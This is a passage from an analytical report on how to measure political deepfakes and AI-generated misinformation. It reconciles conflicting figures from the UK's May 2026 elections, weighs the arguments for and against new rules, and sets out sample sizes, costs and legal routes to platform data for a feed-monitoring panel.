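The same method applies to false denials. Suppose an accurate report of a scandal reaches four million voters, and two million of them also hear the politician call it fake. If belief falls by eight percentage points, as it did in Schiff and colleagues' experiment with written reports, 160,000 fewer people believe a true story. By the same crude calculation, which ignores inattention and fading, the fake video in the example would sway 50,000 voters. Doubt could therefore affect more people than deception simply because real scandals get more news coverage than most fakes. But the participants who read the false denials didn't see journalists produce further evidence, as voters in a real scandal often would. Voters who already knew the politician might also react as Ardol's commenters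 did.

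## One election measured several ways: the United Kingdom in May 2026

On 7 May 2026 voters in the UK elected councils in much of England and new parliaments in Scotland and Wales. The think tank Demos later announced that about 16.5 million adults had seen political deepfakes in the month before. The Electoral Commission, which regulates UK elections, scanned about three million posts and found ten that it considered seriously misleading.

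### The Demos poll

The 16.5 million figure comes from an online poll by the company Opinium, reported in *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026). Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults between 30 April and 6 May and weighted the results to be nationally and politically representative. Extra interviews brought the Scottish and Welsh samples up to 1,000 people each.

Thirty per cent of respondents said that, in the weeks before the vote, they had come across a deepfake of a candidate or other politician online, or another AI-generated picture, recording or video about one. Another 39% were unsure (Cooke, 2026), so at most about 31% said no.

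Demos's total of 16.5 million is 30% of the UK's roughly 55 million adults. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 15.4 to 17.6 million, and the other uncertainties are larger. Gulf Today reported that 16.5 million adults "were exposed to political deepfakes", which presents people's beliefs about what they had seen as fact and counts every AI-generated picture of a politician as a deepfake.

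### What the other sources found

The Electoral Commission's own surveys about the same elections produced much lower figures. In Wales, 12% of people said they had seen deepfake material (Betteley, 2026, *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign*), as did around one in ten in England (Lowther, 2026, *Learning from the 2026 elections*). More than half of respondents in each country said they had seen misinformation of some kind.

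These figures are also lower than the Commission's for the 2024 general election, when about a quarter of voters reported seeing or hearing a deepfake, according to Eichler (2026). Reported exposure more than halved in two years while the tools improved. But a general election attracts more attention than council elections, the Commission may have changed its question, and people may have become worse at recognising deepfakes.

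The Commission piloted its scan of posts with a Home Office unit. The pilot ran from April to June and covered England, Scotland and Wales (Electoral Commission, 2026). The software looked for AI-generated audio and video meant to mislead voters or falsely depict candidates. Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, gave the results at a party conference in October (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). The software flagged 147 items, and human reviewers judged ten of them "really quite misleading". The Commission referred those ten to the platforms or the police. Rangarajan said they had not had a giant effect.

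In an earlier account of the pilot, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told MPs on 19 May that the Commission had found ten concerning examples in 900,000 posts (Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). If both accounts are right, the Commission found no new cases in the next two million posts. That is plausible if most of those posts date from after polling day, but then the rate during the campaign was about one in 90,000 rather than one in 300,000.

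Neither rate includes fakes that the software missed, because people reviewed only what it flagged. Even if it missed most fakes, seriously misleading ones would still have been rare. The worst detectors in the crisis-video test caught 1.4% of generated clips after heavy recompression and editing. If the Commission's software also caught only 1.4%, there would have been about 700 seriously misleading items, or one post in 4,200.

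Full Fact wrote more than 15 fact-checks during five weeks of campaigning. Its *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes a fake image of Sarah Pochin, an MP for the right-wing party Reform UK, and a fake video of people in the street saying how they would vote. An independent candidate in Glasgow posted two AI-generated videos of himself meeting voters and speaking at rallies. He labelled them "illustrative" and told Full Fact that the events were not real.

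But Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign was into paper leaflets. It found more than a dozen with misleading, unsourced or poorly supported claims about how people were likely to vote, often presented as bar charts.

In February, before the campaign, YouGov surveyed 1,517 people in Scotland for the Scottish Election Study, an academic project. It asked a random half of them how much influence four threats would have on the May election: AI-generated fake news, deepfakes, foreign trolls and "dark money", meaning political funding from hidden sources. Nearly everyone had heard of AI-generated fake news, and most expected it to have at least a fair amount of influence. About 30% had never heard of dark money (Carman, 2026, *Fake News, Real Concern*).

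| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinium for Demos | UK adults who said they had seen a deepfake or AI-generated item about a politician | 30% |
| Electoral Commission survey, Wales | People who said they had seen deepfake material | 12% |
| Electoral Commission survey, England | People who said they had seen deepfake material | about 10% |
| Electoral Commission pilot | Posts that reviewers judged seriously misleading | 10 in about 3 million |
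| Full Fact | Fact-checks about the campaign, on any subject | more than 15 |
| Carman, Scotland, February | People who expected AI-generated fake news to have at least a fair amount of influence | a majority |

### Where the 30% could come from

Part of the gap between 30% and the Commission's 10% to 12% probably comes from the polls' different definitions. Opinium's respondents could say yes because of a joke video, a party's AI-generated campaign graphic or the Glasgow candidate's labelled clips, while the Commission's figures are for the narrower category of deepfake material. The polls may also have asked about different periods, since the Commission published its results months later. A pollster could isolate the effect of the definition by giving each wording to a random half of the same sample. This would add almost nothing to the cost of a poll, but neither organisation has reported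 doing it.

Many of the items had nothing to do with the elections. Donald Trump was the most common subject, named by 45%, followed by the Labour prime minister Keir Starmer (36%) and the Reform leader Nigel Farage (27%). Cooke gives these as shares of "people", but 45% of people can't have seen a deepfake of Trump if only 30% had seen one of any politician, so they must be shares of that 30%. That would mean about 13.5% of adults had seen an AI-generated item about Trump. If none of them had seen one about anybody else, 16.5% of adults, or about nine million people, would have seen one about another politician. The true figure lies between nine and 16.5 million, and Opinium could work it out from its own records by counting the respondents who named only Trump.

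A few posts could also have reached many people. If each adult viewed 1,000 posts of the kind the Commission scanned during the month, and the ten misleading posts it found had only average audiences, about 0.3% of adults would have seen one. To reach 30% of adults, the ten would have needed about 100 times the average audience. Viral posts can reach audiences that large because most posts get very few views, but this is hard to reconcile with Rangarajan's remark about the posts' effect. Most of the people who answered yes to Opinium were probably thinking of something else.

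They may have been thinking of posts with much larger audiences. Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent who investigates social media, told the same committee of MPs that accounts sharing AI fakes get millions of views for a single post. Sixteen per cent of respondents said they had seen political deepfakes more than five times. That implies at least 60 million sightings in a month if the 16% is a share of all adults, or at least 30 million if it is a share of the 30%. Twenty posts with three million British views each would be enough to reach the higher figure, and ten would be enough for the lower. Platforms know how many different people in the UK saw each post, but outsiders generally see at most a worldwide total of views.

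Some respondents must have mistaken authentic material for AI. As an earlier calculation showed, a 1% chance of error on each of 36 authentic items would produce a 30% result with no deepfakes. During the campaign, the Scottish National Party edited a photograph of its leader, John Swinney, to make a billboard behind him clearer. The edit left distortions, and social media users questioned whether the picture was AI-generated, although it showed a real event. To test whether such mistakes explain the survey result, researchers would need to show the people who answered the exposure question items of known origin from the campaign, some authentic and some AI-generated. Sippy and colleagues did part of this in 2024 by using invented deepfakes to measure false memories, but no comparable test for May 2026 seems to exist.

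Suspicion may also vary with politics. In Carman's survey, Labour voters were the most worried about the four threats and Reform voters the least. Carman's explanation is that people worry about manipulation when they think it targets their own side. If worried people are also quicker to call a clip fake, Labour voters would report more deepfakes than Reform voters even if their feeds were identical. Comparing reported exposure by party would be a start, but it couldn't separate suspicion from real differences between the groups' feeds.

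Respondents may also have included things they saw before the month the survey asked about. Spring had investigated AI-generated videos of shoppers complaining about halal meat and of marchers at "patriotic" events. These videos got a lot of attention around the local elections, but people had been sharing them for months. Clips of Trump circulate all year. Someone who saw such a clip in February could easily remember seeing it in April. A weekly survey during the campaign would reduce these errors, and dated records from people who donated their feeds would remove them. Nobody seems to have collected such records from British voters for this election.

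Finally, fact-checkers and the Commission must have missed some fakes. Full Fact's software monitored candidates' social media accounts and flagged claims that its staff had already debunked, while a tip line collected examples from readers. Together, they could easily miss a new fake from an anonymous account or one in a family WhatsApp group. The Commission's pilot covered only audio and video, which excluded still images like the one of Pochin. It would be simple to check how many of the Commission's ten cases are also among those Full Fact has published, but the lists are too short for a reliable capture–recapture estimate of the total.

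The 30% figure may also be too low as a measure of how many people saw AI-generated political content. Many of the 39% who were unsure may have seen some. Spring's supermarket videos don't show a politician, so someone who had watched ten of them should still have answered no. People who thought a fake was real would also have answered no.

The surveys and the pilot probably differ because they counted different things. The pilot searched for a small number of dangerous fabrications, while the poll recorded almost any AI-generated item that people noticed and connected with a politician. The gap between the two sets of surveys is harder to explain without knowing how much the wording mattered.

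### Simon and Altay's case that the danger is overrated

The sceptics' strongest argument is that votes are very hard to change by any means, however many deepfakes people saw. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which put the average effect on people's choice of candidate at zero. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters affected turnout only slightly. If professionals with large budgets have so little effect, one amateur clip among thousands of posts should have even less.

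The British evidence gives this argument some support. Stockwell told MPs that he and his colleagues found only 16 cases of viral AI deepfakes or other AI disinformation during the 2024 general election campaign. He also said that about 6% of voters could recall a specific political deepfake. That figure seems to be Sippy and colleagues' average recall rate per deepfake, not the share of voters who remembered at least one.

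Older methods of deception that don't require AI also remain effective at reaching people. Before a Scottish by-election in 2025, Reform spent an estimated £20,000 to £25,000 on Facebook advertisements built around a selectively edited video of the Scottish Labour leader, Anas Sarwar. Carman reports that, according to text on the video, Sarwar had promised to prioritise the Pakistani community, but he made no such promise in the original footage. The advertisements got more than a million impressions.

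Simon and Altay wrote about the elections of 2023 and 2024, and video generators have improved a great deal since then. PoliticsHome reports that experts and politicians now worry less about a single viral deepfake than about a flood of synthetic content, and it names Google's video generator Veo 3 as one of the tools making fakes more realistic. These changes weaken any argument based on how few deepfakes there were in 2024. They weaken the argument about persuasion less, because the advertisements in the persuasion experiments already looked real and still changed few minds. But a fake can show a candidate committing a crime that never happened, which an honest advertisement can't do, so the experiments may understate what the most damaging fakes could achieve.

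They are even less useful for judging fakes about the election itself. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was cancelled. A supporter who believed it might have stayed at home without changing any political opinion. Rangarajan thinks a similar fake in Britain would affect a significant number of votes. Connolly won, and nobody has measured how many people the Irish video kept at home.

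Simon and Altay also argue that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in and satisfaction with democracy. Consistent with this, Carman found in his survey that people who were more worried about the four threats were less satisfied with how democracy was working in Scotland, even after he adjusted for age, gender, social grade, party and views on independence. But Carman points out that dissatisfied people may be more inclined to believe that someone is manipulating elections. Full Fact's poll, in which about 22% of adults said concern about misinformation had made them less likely to vote, can't settle the question either.

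An experiment could separate cause from effect by showing a random half of respondents a headline about 16.5 million people seeing deepfakes, then asking everyone how satisfied they are with democracy. In their experiments on warnings, Ternovski and colleagues measured a different harm, doubt about authentic videos.

Ofcom's advisers on misinformation, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), raised another objection to alarm in their October report, writing that overreacting to false information may be an even greater threat than the false information itself. They were concerned about freedom of expression, so their warning is an argument for narrow rules more than a judgement about how common deepfakes are.

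### Demos and Full Fact's case for new rules

The Opinium poll can't support Demos's description of the situation as a "democratic emergency" if that means deepfakes changed the results in May. Among people who had seen political deepfakes, 56% said the content showed its subject negatively, but Opinium didn't measure whether anyone thought worse of the politician afterwards. Many viewers may have already agreed with the message. Spring found people commenting under AI-generated videos that they knew the footage was fake but agreed with the message.

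Demos's better argument is that the country shouldn't wait for proof of a changed result before it prepares. Even the Commission's lower figures represent millions of people. The worst case is a fake in the last days of a close contest, when there is little time to correct it. A fake that moved 50 votes would never show up in a national poll but could decide a council seat. Stockwell's review of the 2025 elections abroad, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025), gives a reason to expect attempts. It describes AI misuse that aimed to reduce turnout, as well as financial scams and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk.

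In its briefing on political deepfakes, Full Fact argues that the law is out of date. The Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it a crime to publish false statements about a candidate's character or conduct to influence an election, but Parliament wrote it for printed leaflets, and it doesn't explicitly mention synthetic video or cloned voices. In 2025 the MP George Freeman told the police about a widely shared deepfake in which he appeared to defect to Reform, but it reportedly didn't meet the test for a criminal offence.

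Azzurra Moores of Demos told MPs that the Commission had asked X to remove an account spreading a great deal of election misinformation. X refused because the account hadn't broken its policies. Demos proposed clearer legal duties for platforms and AI developers, and a central public library of paid political advertisements. The government did not adopt Demos's proposals on AI-generated election misinformation.

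Some of the harm that rules could address doesn't depend on votes or large audiences. Stockwell told MPs that there were pornographic deepfakes of female politicians during the 2024 campaign, and that some deepfakes prompted violent comments against the MPs they showed. Such abuse can harm the person targeted and may discourage others from standing, even if only a few hundred people see it. The case for protecting candidates from it therefore doesn't depend on the size of Opinium's figure.

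On 1 December the government rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians. According to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026), its reason was that there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made something. The results for detectors support this, and it is a serious objection to any rule that depends on proving how someone made a video. It is a weaker objection to a rule against knowingly showing candidates saying things they never said, because people can know that a video of them is false without a detector, as Freeman knew that he hadn't joined Reform.

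## What a sound monitoring system needs

The British figures don't fit together because each organisation chose its own definition, period and method. A monitoring system has to meet seven requirements to avoid this failure and the others described so far.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Name the harm and the denominator | Counts of "AI content" mix jokes with fraud, and the same posts can be 1% of a platform's posts and reach 40% of its users |
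| Sample by views, not by flags | Flags show what moderators and volunteers noticed, and a count of flagged posts ignores audience size |
| Measure recognition alongside exposure | If 30% of people report a deepfake, they may have seen none or several each |
| Track false dismissal of authentic content as its own indicator | In an exposure survey, someone who rejects a real video looks like someone who saw a fake |
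| Keep definitions stable, and re-estimate old periods when detection improves | Better detection alone can look like growth |
| Publish uncertainty from every source | The choice of search terms widened SIMODS's interval for TikTok from under 5 points to 13 |
| Cover private channels | Fraud and sexual deepfakes mostly happen where nobody can sample posts |

A monitoring system needs to name each harm and measure it in its own unit. For election fakes, this could be the share of political posts people view in a week that contain unlabelled deepfakes of politicians. For voice-cloning fraud, it could be money lost per 1,000 adults in a year. A single index of AI harm would have to weigh the theft of £500 against the humiliation of a teenager, and changing the weights could reverse the trend.

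Monitors need to archive posts so that they can re-estimate earlier figures when detection improves. Suppose misleading AI-generated posts make up 1% of views in two successive years. Experts catch 60% of them in the first year and, with better tools, 90% in the second, so the published figure rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. If the monitors kept the first year's posts, they can apply the new tools to them and find that the share of views did not change.

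Platforms' rules make such an archive difficult. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, explain that Meta sends researchers lists of posts that have become unavailable and requires them to delete their copies. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete posts that are no longer available. These rules protect users who regret a post, but they also destroy evidence needed to revise estimates. In Bekavac and Mayer's test, 46% of political TikTok posts had disappeared within weeks, compared with 21% of other posts. A legal exemption for a secure archive would solve the problem.

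### A panel that links feeds, answers and tests

One workable design would record people's feeds, survey them about the same week and test their judgement. The monitors invite a random sample of adults and sign up 3,000. For one week, software on each volunteer's phone and computer saves the public posts that appear, which gives about 4.2 million records if people see 200 posts a day. The volunteers then answer a survey about the AI-generated content they believe they saw that week. Afterwards they judge 15 items of known origin, ten authentic and five AI-generated. The test has to come last because taking it first would make people more suspicious when they answered the survey. Meanwhile, experts trace the origin of a few posts drawn at random from each person's record.

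Suppose AI-generated mis/disinformation makes up 1% of what people see, and the monitors want a 95% margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. The number of posts that the experts must check is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

This formula assumes that the draws are independent, but posts from one person's feed tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of posts per person and ρ measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.05, which is an assumption, the monitors need these numbers:

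| Posts checked per person | People needed | Posts checked in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 10,900 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 13,800 |
| 50 | 660 | 32,800 |

Sampling four posts from each of the 3,000 volunteers would mean 12,000 checks and a margin of error just under 0.2 percentage points. If some feeds are full of AI-generated posts and ρ is 0.2, the margin grows to 0.23 points. The workload is realistic because SIMODS's fact-checkers judged as many posts in each wave, although tracing a picture's origin can take longer than checking a claim. Taking the same number of posts from everyone measures the average adult's feed. To estimate the share of all views, the monitors would have to give heavy users more weight.

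These margins also hold only if the experts make no mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 0.5% of authentic posts, they would add 59 false alarms to 120 true cases. A second expert could remove most of these errors by tracing every flagged post again, which would take fewer than 200 extra checks. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough to correct for it would take about 8,500 authentic test items.

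A detector could save the experts work even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose it screens 30,000 posts, ten per volunteer. It catches 70% of the AI-generated mis/disinformation and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The experts then trace the roughly 500 flagged posts and a random 5,000 of the rest. The margin of error is again just under 0.2 points, with fewer than half as many checks. The experts need the random 5,000 to estimate how much the detector missed.

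Rarer harms need a different approach. If one view in 2,000 goes to a political deepfake, the 12,000 posts will contain only about six. Software can instead search all 4.2 million records for copies of fakes that fact-checkers have already identified. This gives only a minimum, because no list of known fakes is complete. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research on tip lines, where people send suspicious content, in which new users kept sending items that nobody had submitted before.

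Linking the records to the survey shows how reliable the answers are. Suppose 900 of 3,000 volunteers say they saw a political deepfake, and the search finds known deepfakes in 300 people's records. If 120 of those 300 reported seeing one, and so did 780 of the other 2,700, the reporting rates are 40% and 29%. The answers would then be weak evidence of who had seen one. Some of the 780 may have seen deepfakes that aren't on the list, so the monitors should ask them to identify the posts they meant and have the experts trace those.

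The 15-item test provides hit and false-alarm rates for each group. With four age groups of 750 people, each group judges 7,500 authentic items, enough to measure a false-alarm rate near 20% to within about 1.5 points, even if some people are much more suspicious than others. But people raise more false alarms in a test than while scrolling, so using the test rates in the correction formula would remove too many reported sightings. The test rates are more useful for comparing groups and years, and the linked records are a better guide to errors in everyday use.

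The test can also supply the indicator of false dismissal. Half of the authentic items should be important material, such as footage of an attack or a recording of a minister. The indicator is the share of judgements in which people call these items fake, with "not sure" answers counted separately. The monitors should use a large, changing pool of items and repeat some unpublished ones each time. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of an odd-looking set of photographs for a rise in public suspicion.

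A feed panel can't cover phone calls. If 1% of adults lose money to a cloned voice each year, a survey needs the same 9,500 people to measure that rate to within 0.2 points. National crime surveys in Britain and the US already interview more people than that, so adding questions to them would be cheaper than starting a new survey. The questions should cover what happened and how much money the victim lost, since victims often can't tell whether a voice was a clone. For private chats, the panel could ask volunteers to donate much-forwarded messages, as Garimella did in India. It would still miss messages that circulate only within a family or a school class.

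### Cost, consent and planted fakes

Paying 3,000 volunteers £40 each would cost £120,000. At ten minutes each, 12,000 expert checks would take 2,000 hours and cost £80,000 at £40 an hour. These prices are assumptions, and recruitment, software and secure storage would add a good deal. A national regulator could afford a yearly wave, but a university department that depends on short grants probably could not. For this reason, Science Feedback asks the European Commission, governments and foundations to fund a permanent monitoring panel. It has an interest in the panel being funded, since it would be an obvious candidate to run it.

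To protect the people whose posts appear in a volunteer's feed, the software should save only public posts by default, let volunteers delete anything before they send it, and remove the names of private individuals. It should also switch off in banking and messaging apps.

People who agree to share their feeds as well as answer a survey may be unusually trusting. To check this, the monitoring team can invite a random part of the original sample to answer only the survey. If this group reports seeing much more AI-generated content than the volunteers who share their feeds, either the volunteers are not typical or the recording has changed what they look at.

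Planting fakes in a volunteer's live feed would be the most realistic test, but the volunteer might believe one and repeat it before the researchers explained. Publishing fakes on a platform would also deceive people who never joined the study. A test at the end of the week is safer because volunteers know some items are false, and researchers can give the answers straight away. Researchers should not invent new scandals about living politicians or use sexual content of any kind. Telling volunteers the answers may not undo all the harm, because Petrova reported that even people who recognise a deepfake may think less of its subject.

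### What European law supplies

With good platform data, monitors would depend less on volunteers. The EU has gone furthest towards requiring platforms to provide it, through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Researchers can ask platforms directly for public data under Article 40(12). For non-public data, they apply to national regulators under Article 40(4). Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reports that this second route opened in late October 2025.

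Access to non-public data has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the data specialist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for platform data. The team, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator, which oversees TikTok, rejected the application in February on five of seven criteria. They hadn't proved they were researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages,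 and they hadn't shown enough about data security, commercial independence, their choice of data and what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure. That is sensible, but a monitor with no lawyers would struggle to do this, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

SIMODS had trouble getting both public and non-public data. In January 2025, X refused its request for public posts, saying the project didn't meet the law's requirements, and by February 2026 X had not answered an appeal. On 12 January 2026, Science Feedback filed six requests for non-public data on accounts' earnings, and it had received no reply when it published its report in March. The lack of a reply is weaker evidence of obstruction than X's refusal, since the decision on Goanta and Iamnitchi's application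 took about 80 working days.

The European Commission has started to enforce the rules on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researcher access (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). X now has six months from mid-July to offer eligible researchers free access and to stop banning them from scraping (collecting public pages automatically) (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could drop the ban from its contracts and still block scrapers by technical means.

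Access also doesn't guarantee complete data. Bekavac and Mayer ran one automated account on Instagram and another on TikTok during election periods, and saved every post the platforms recommended. When they looked for the same posts through the platforms' research interfaces, they found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. Instagram also sent ordinary users' browsers fields that seemed to record whether it had detected AI, but its research interface left them out.

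The Instagram figure is out of date. Most of the loss came from Meta giving researchers full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the test. The audit also covered just two accounts, both set up to follow politics. But neither interface supplies live broadcasts, posts that vanish after 24 hours, or deleted posts. A monitor that relied on the interfaces would therefore miss many of the fakes that moderators removed after people had seen them.

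Regulators can obtain data that researchers can't. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of these advertisements, with billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated impersonations of public figures, but the Commission doesn't say how many, so its totals measure scam advertising as a whole. Investigators with access to the advertisements could estimate the share that used AI by classifying a random sample of impressions.

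### Indicators, marks and incident reports

The EU also has a framework for the indicators themselves. Its Code of Conduct on Disinformation has counted as a benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act since July 2025. Joining is voluntary, and several platforms dropped some of their commitments in early 2025. To track whether the code works, the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed eight "structural indicators", including the prevalence, sources and audience of disinformation. None is specifically about the false dismissal of authentic content, though the indicator of "users' resilience" could include it.

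The EU's AI Act could make AI-generated content easier to identify. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, and Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that this duty had no grace period. Both duties now apply, but neither covers material from before 2 August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

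The law's timetable should make marked content much more common in late 2026 and early 2027, so a count of marks could surge even if people made no more AI-generated content than before. The law's duties fall on AI providers and users, not on platforms as such, so a mark in a file doesn't guarantee a visible label.

In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting cases. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as the type and severity of harm. If databases and governments adopted it, they could compare cases and remove duplicates more easily. But adoption is voluntary, and the framework would still miss cases that nobody reports.

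### Access in Britain and the United States

| | Public posts | Non-public platform data |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Platforms must give eligible researchers access | Researchers apply to regulators, who had approved none by mid-September 2026 |
| UK | Researchers scrape under uncertain legal conditions | The law allows a scheme, but none exists yet |
| US | No general federal right of access | A bill is in committee |

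The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set up a scheme for online safety research. A taskforce of academics, regulators and others published its proposals in September. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) lists three: clearer guidance on scraping, standard procedures for data donation, and an independent body that would accredit researchers and give them secure access to platforms' data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026), the taskforce report's lead author, describes a gradual move from one-off donations to continuous ones. Continuous donation would suit a feed panel better than the current system, in which people mostly request old records after the event. The new body would take much longer to set up, because nobody has settled its funding or design.

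US senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2025. The National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission would approve research projects, and platforms would have to supply the data. Requests couldn't include direct messages, according to PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, so the law would not reach the channels where much fraud happens. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. American monitors therefore depend on volunteers and whatever data platforms choose to offer.

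### Fakes that nobody can identify

Marks make it easy to identify files from companies that comply, but monitors still need expert checks. Deceivers can avoid or remove marks, so an unmarked file could be authentic or a careful fake. Monitors can also use marked posts to test the experts, by hiding the marks and seeing how many of the posts the experts recognise.

Experts will also miss some new fakes, which then go uncounted. The monitors can measure part of this problem by adding fakes from the newest generators to the experts' queue without telling them. If the experts catch 180 of 300, their hit rate is 60%, give or take 5.5 points, and the monitors can use that rate to correct their estimate of prevalence. The corrected estimate will still be too low if real deceivers use better tools than the monitors do.

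Experts should also be able to answer "can't tell". If 120 of the 12,000 posts are AI-generated mis/disinformation and another 360 make false claims with pictures of unknown origin, the system should report a share between 1% and 4%. Experts will often have to answer "can't tell" for AI-written text, which SIMODS left out.

### Privacy, abuse and alarm

Platforms object that their data are sensitive and that researchers might mishandle them. The risk is real, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic's app that collected the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. According to Bruns, Weller answers that the same platforms regularly sell such data. Bekavac and Palmieri give the example of X, which sold equivalent access for $5,000 a month. These sales undermine the claim that the data are too confidential to share, but they don't show that sharing is harmless,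 because the people in the data didn't agree to the sales either. Having researchers work in a secure facility, from which they can take only totals, answers the privacy objection better than pointing to commercial sales.

Scammers could learn from a detailed report which generators escape labelling. The monitors could release the overall figures immediately, but share those details only with platforms at first and publish them after a few months.

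Publishing alarming numbers may also make people distrust authentic content. Before each release, the monitors can test this by showing a draft summary to a random half of 2,000 people, then asking everyone whether the same authentic clip is real or fake. If 25% of those who read the summary call the clip fake, compared with 20% of those who didn't, the summary is leading more people to dismiss real content. That 5-point difference would exceed the margin of error of about 3.7 points.

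The monitors could then try another wording, such as putting the share of views next to the share of people who saw at least one fake. Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that accurate figures can reassure people who had assumed the problem was worse. Withholding the figures would be a poor solution, because journalists would still have the polls that security companies commission.
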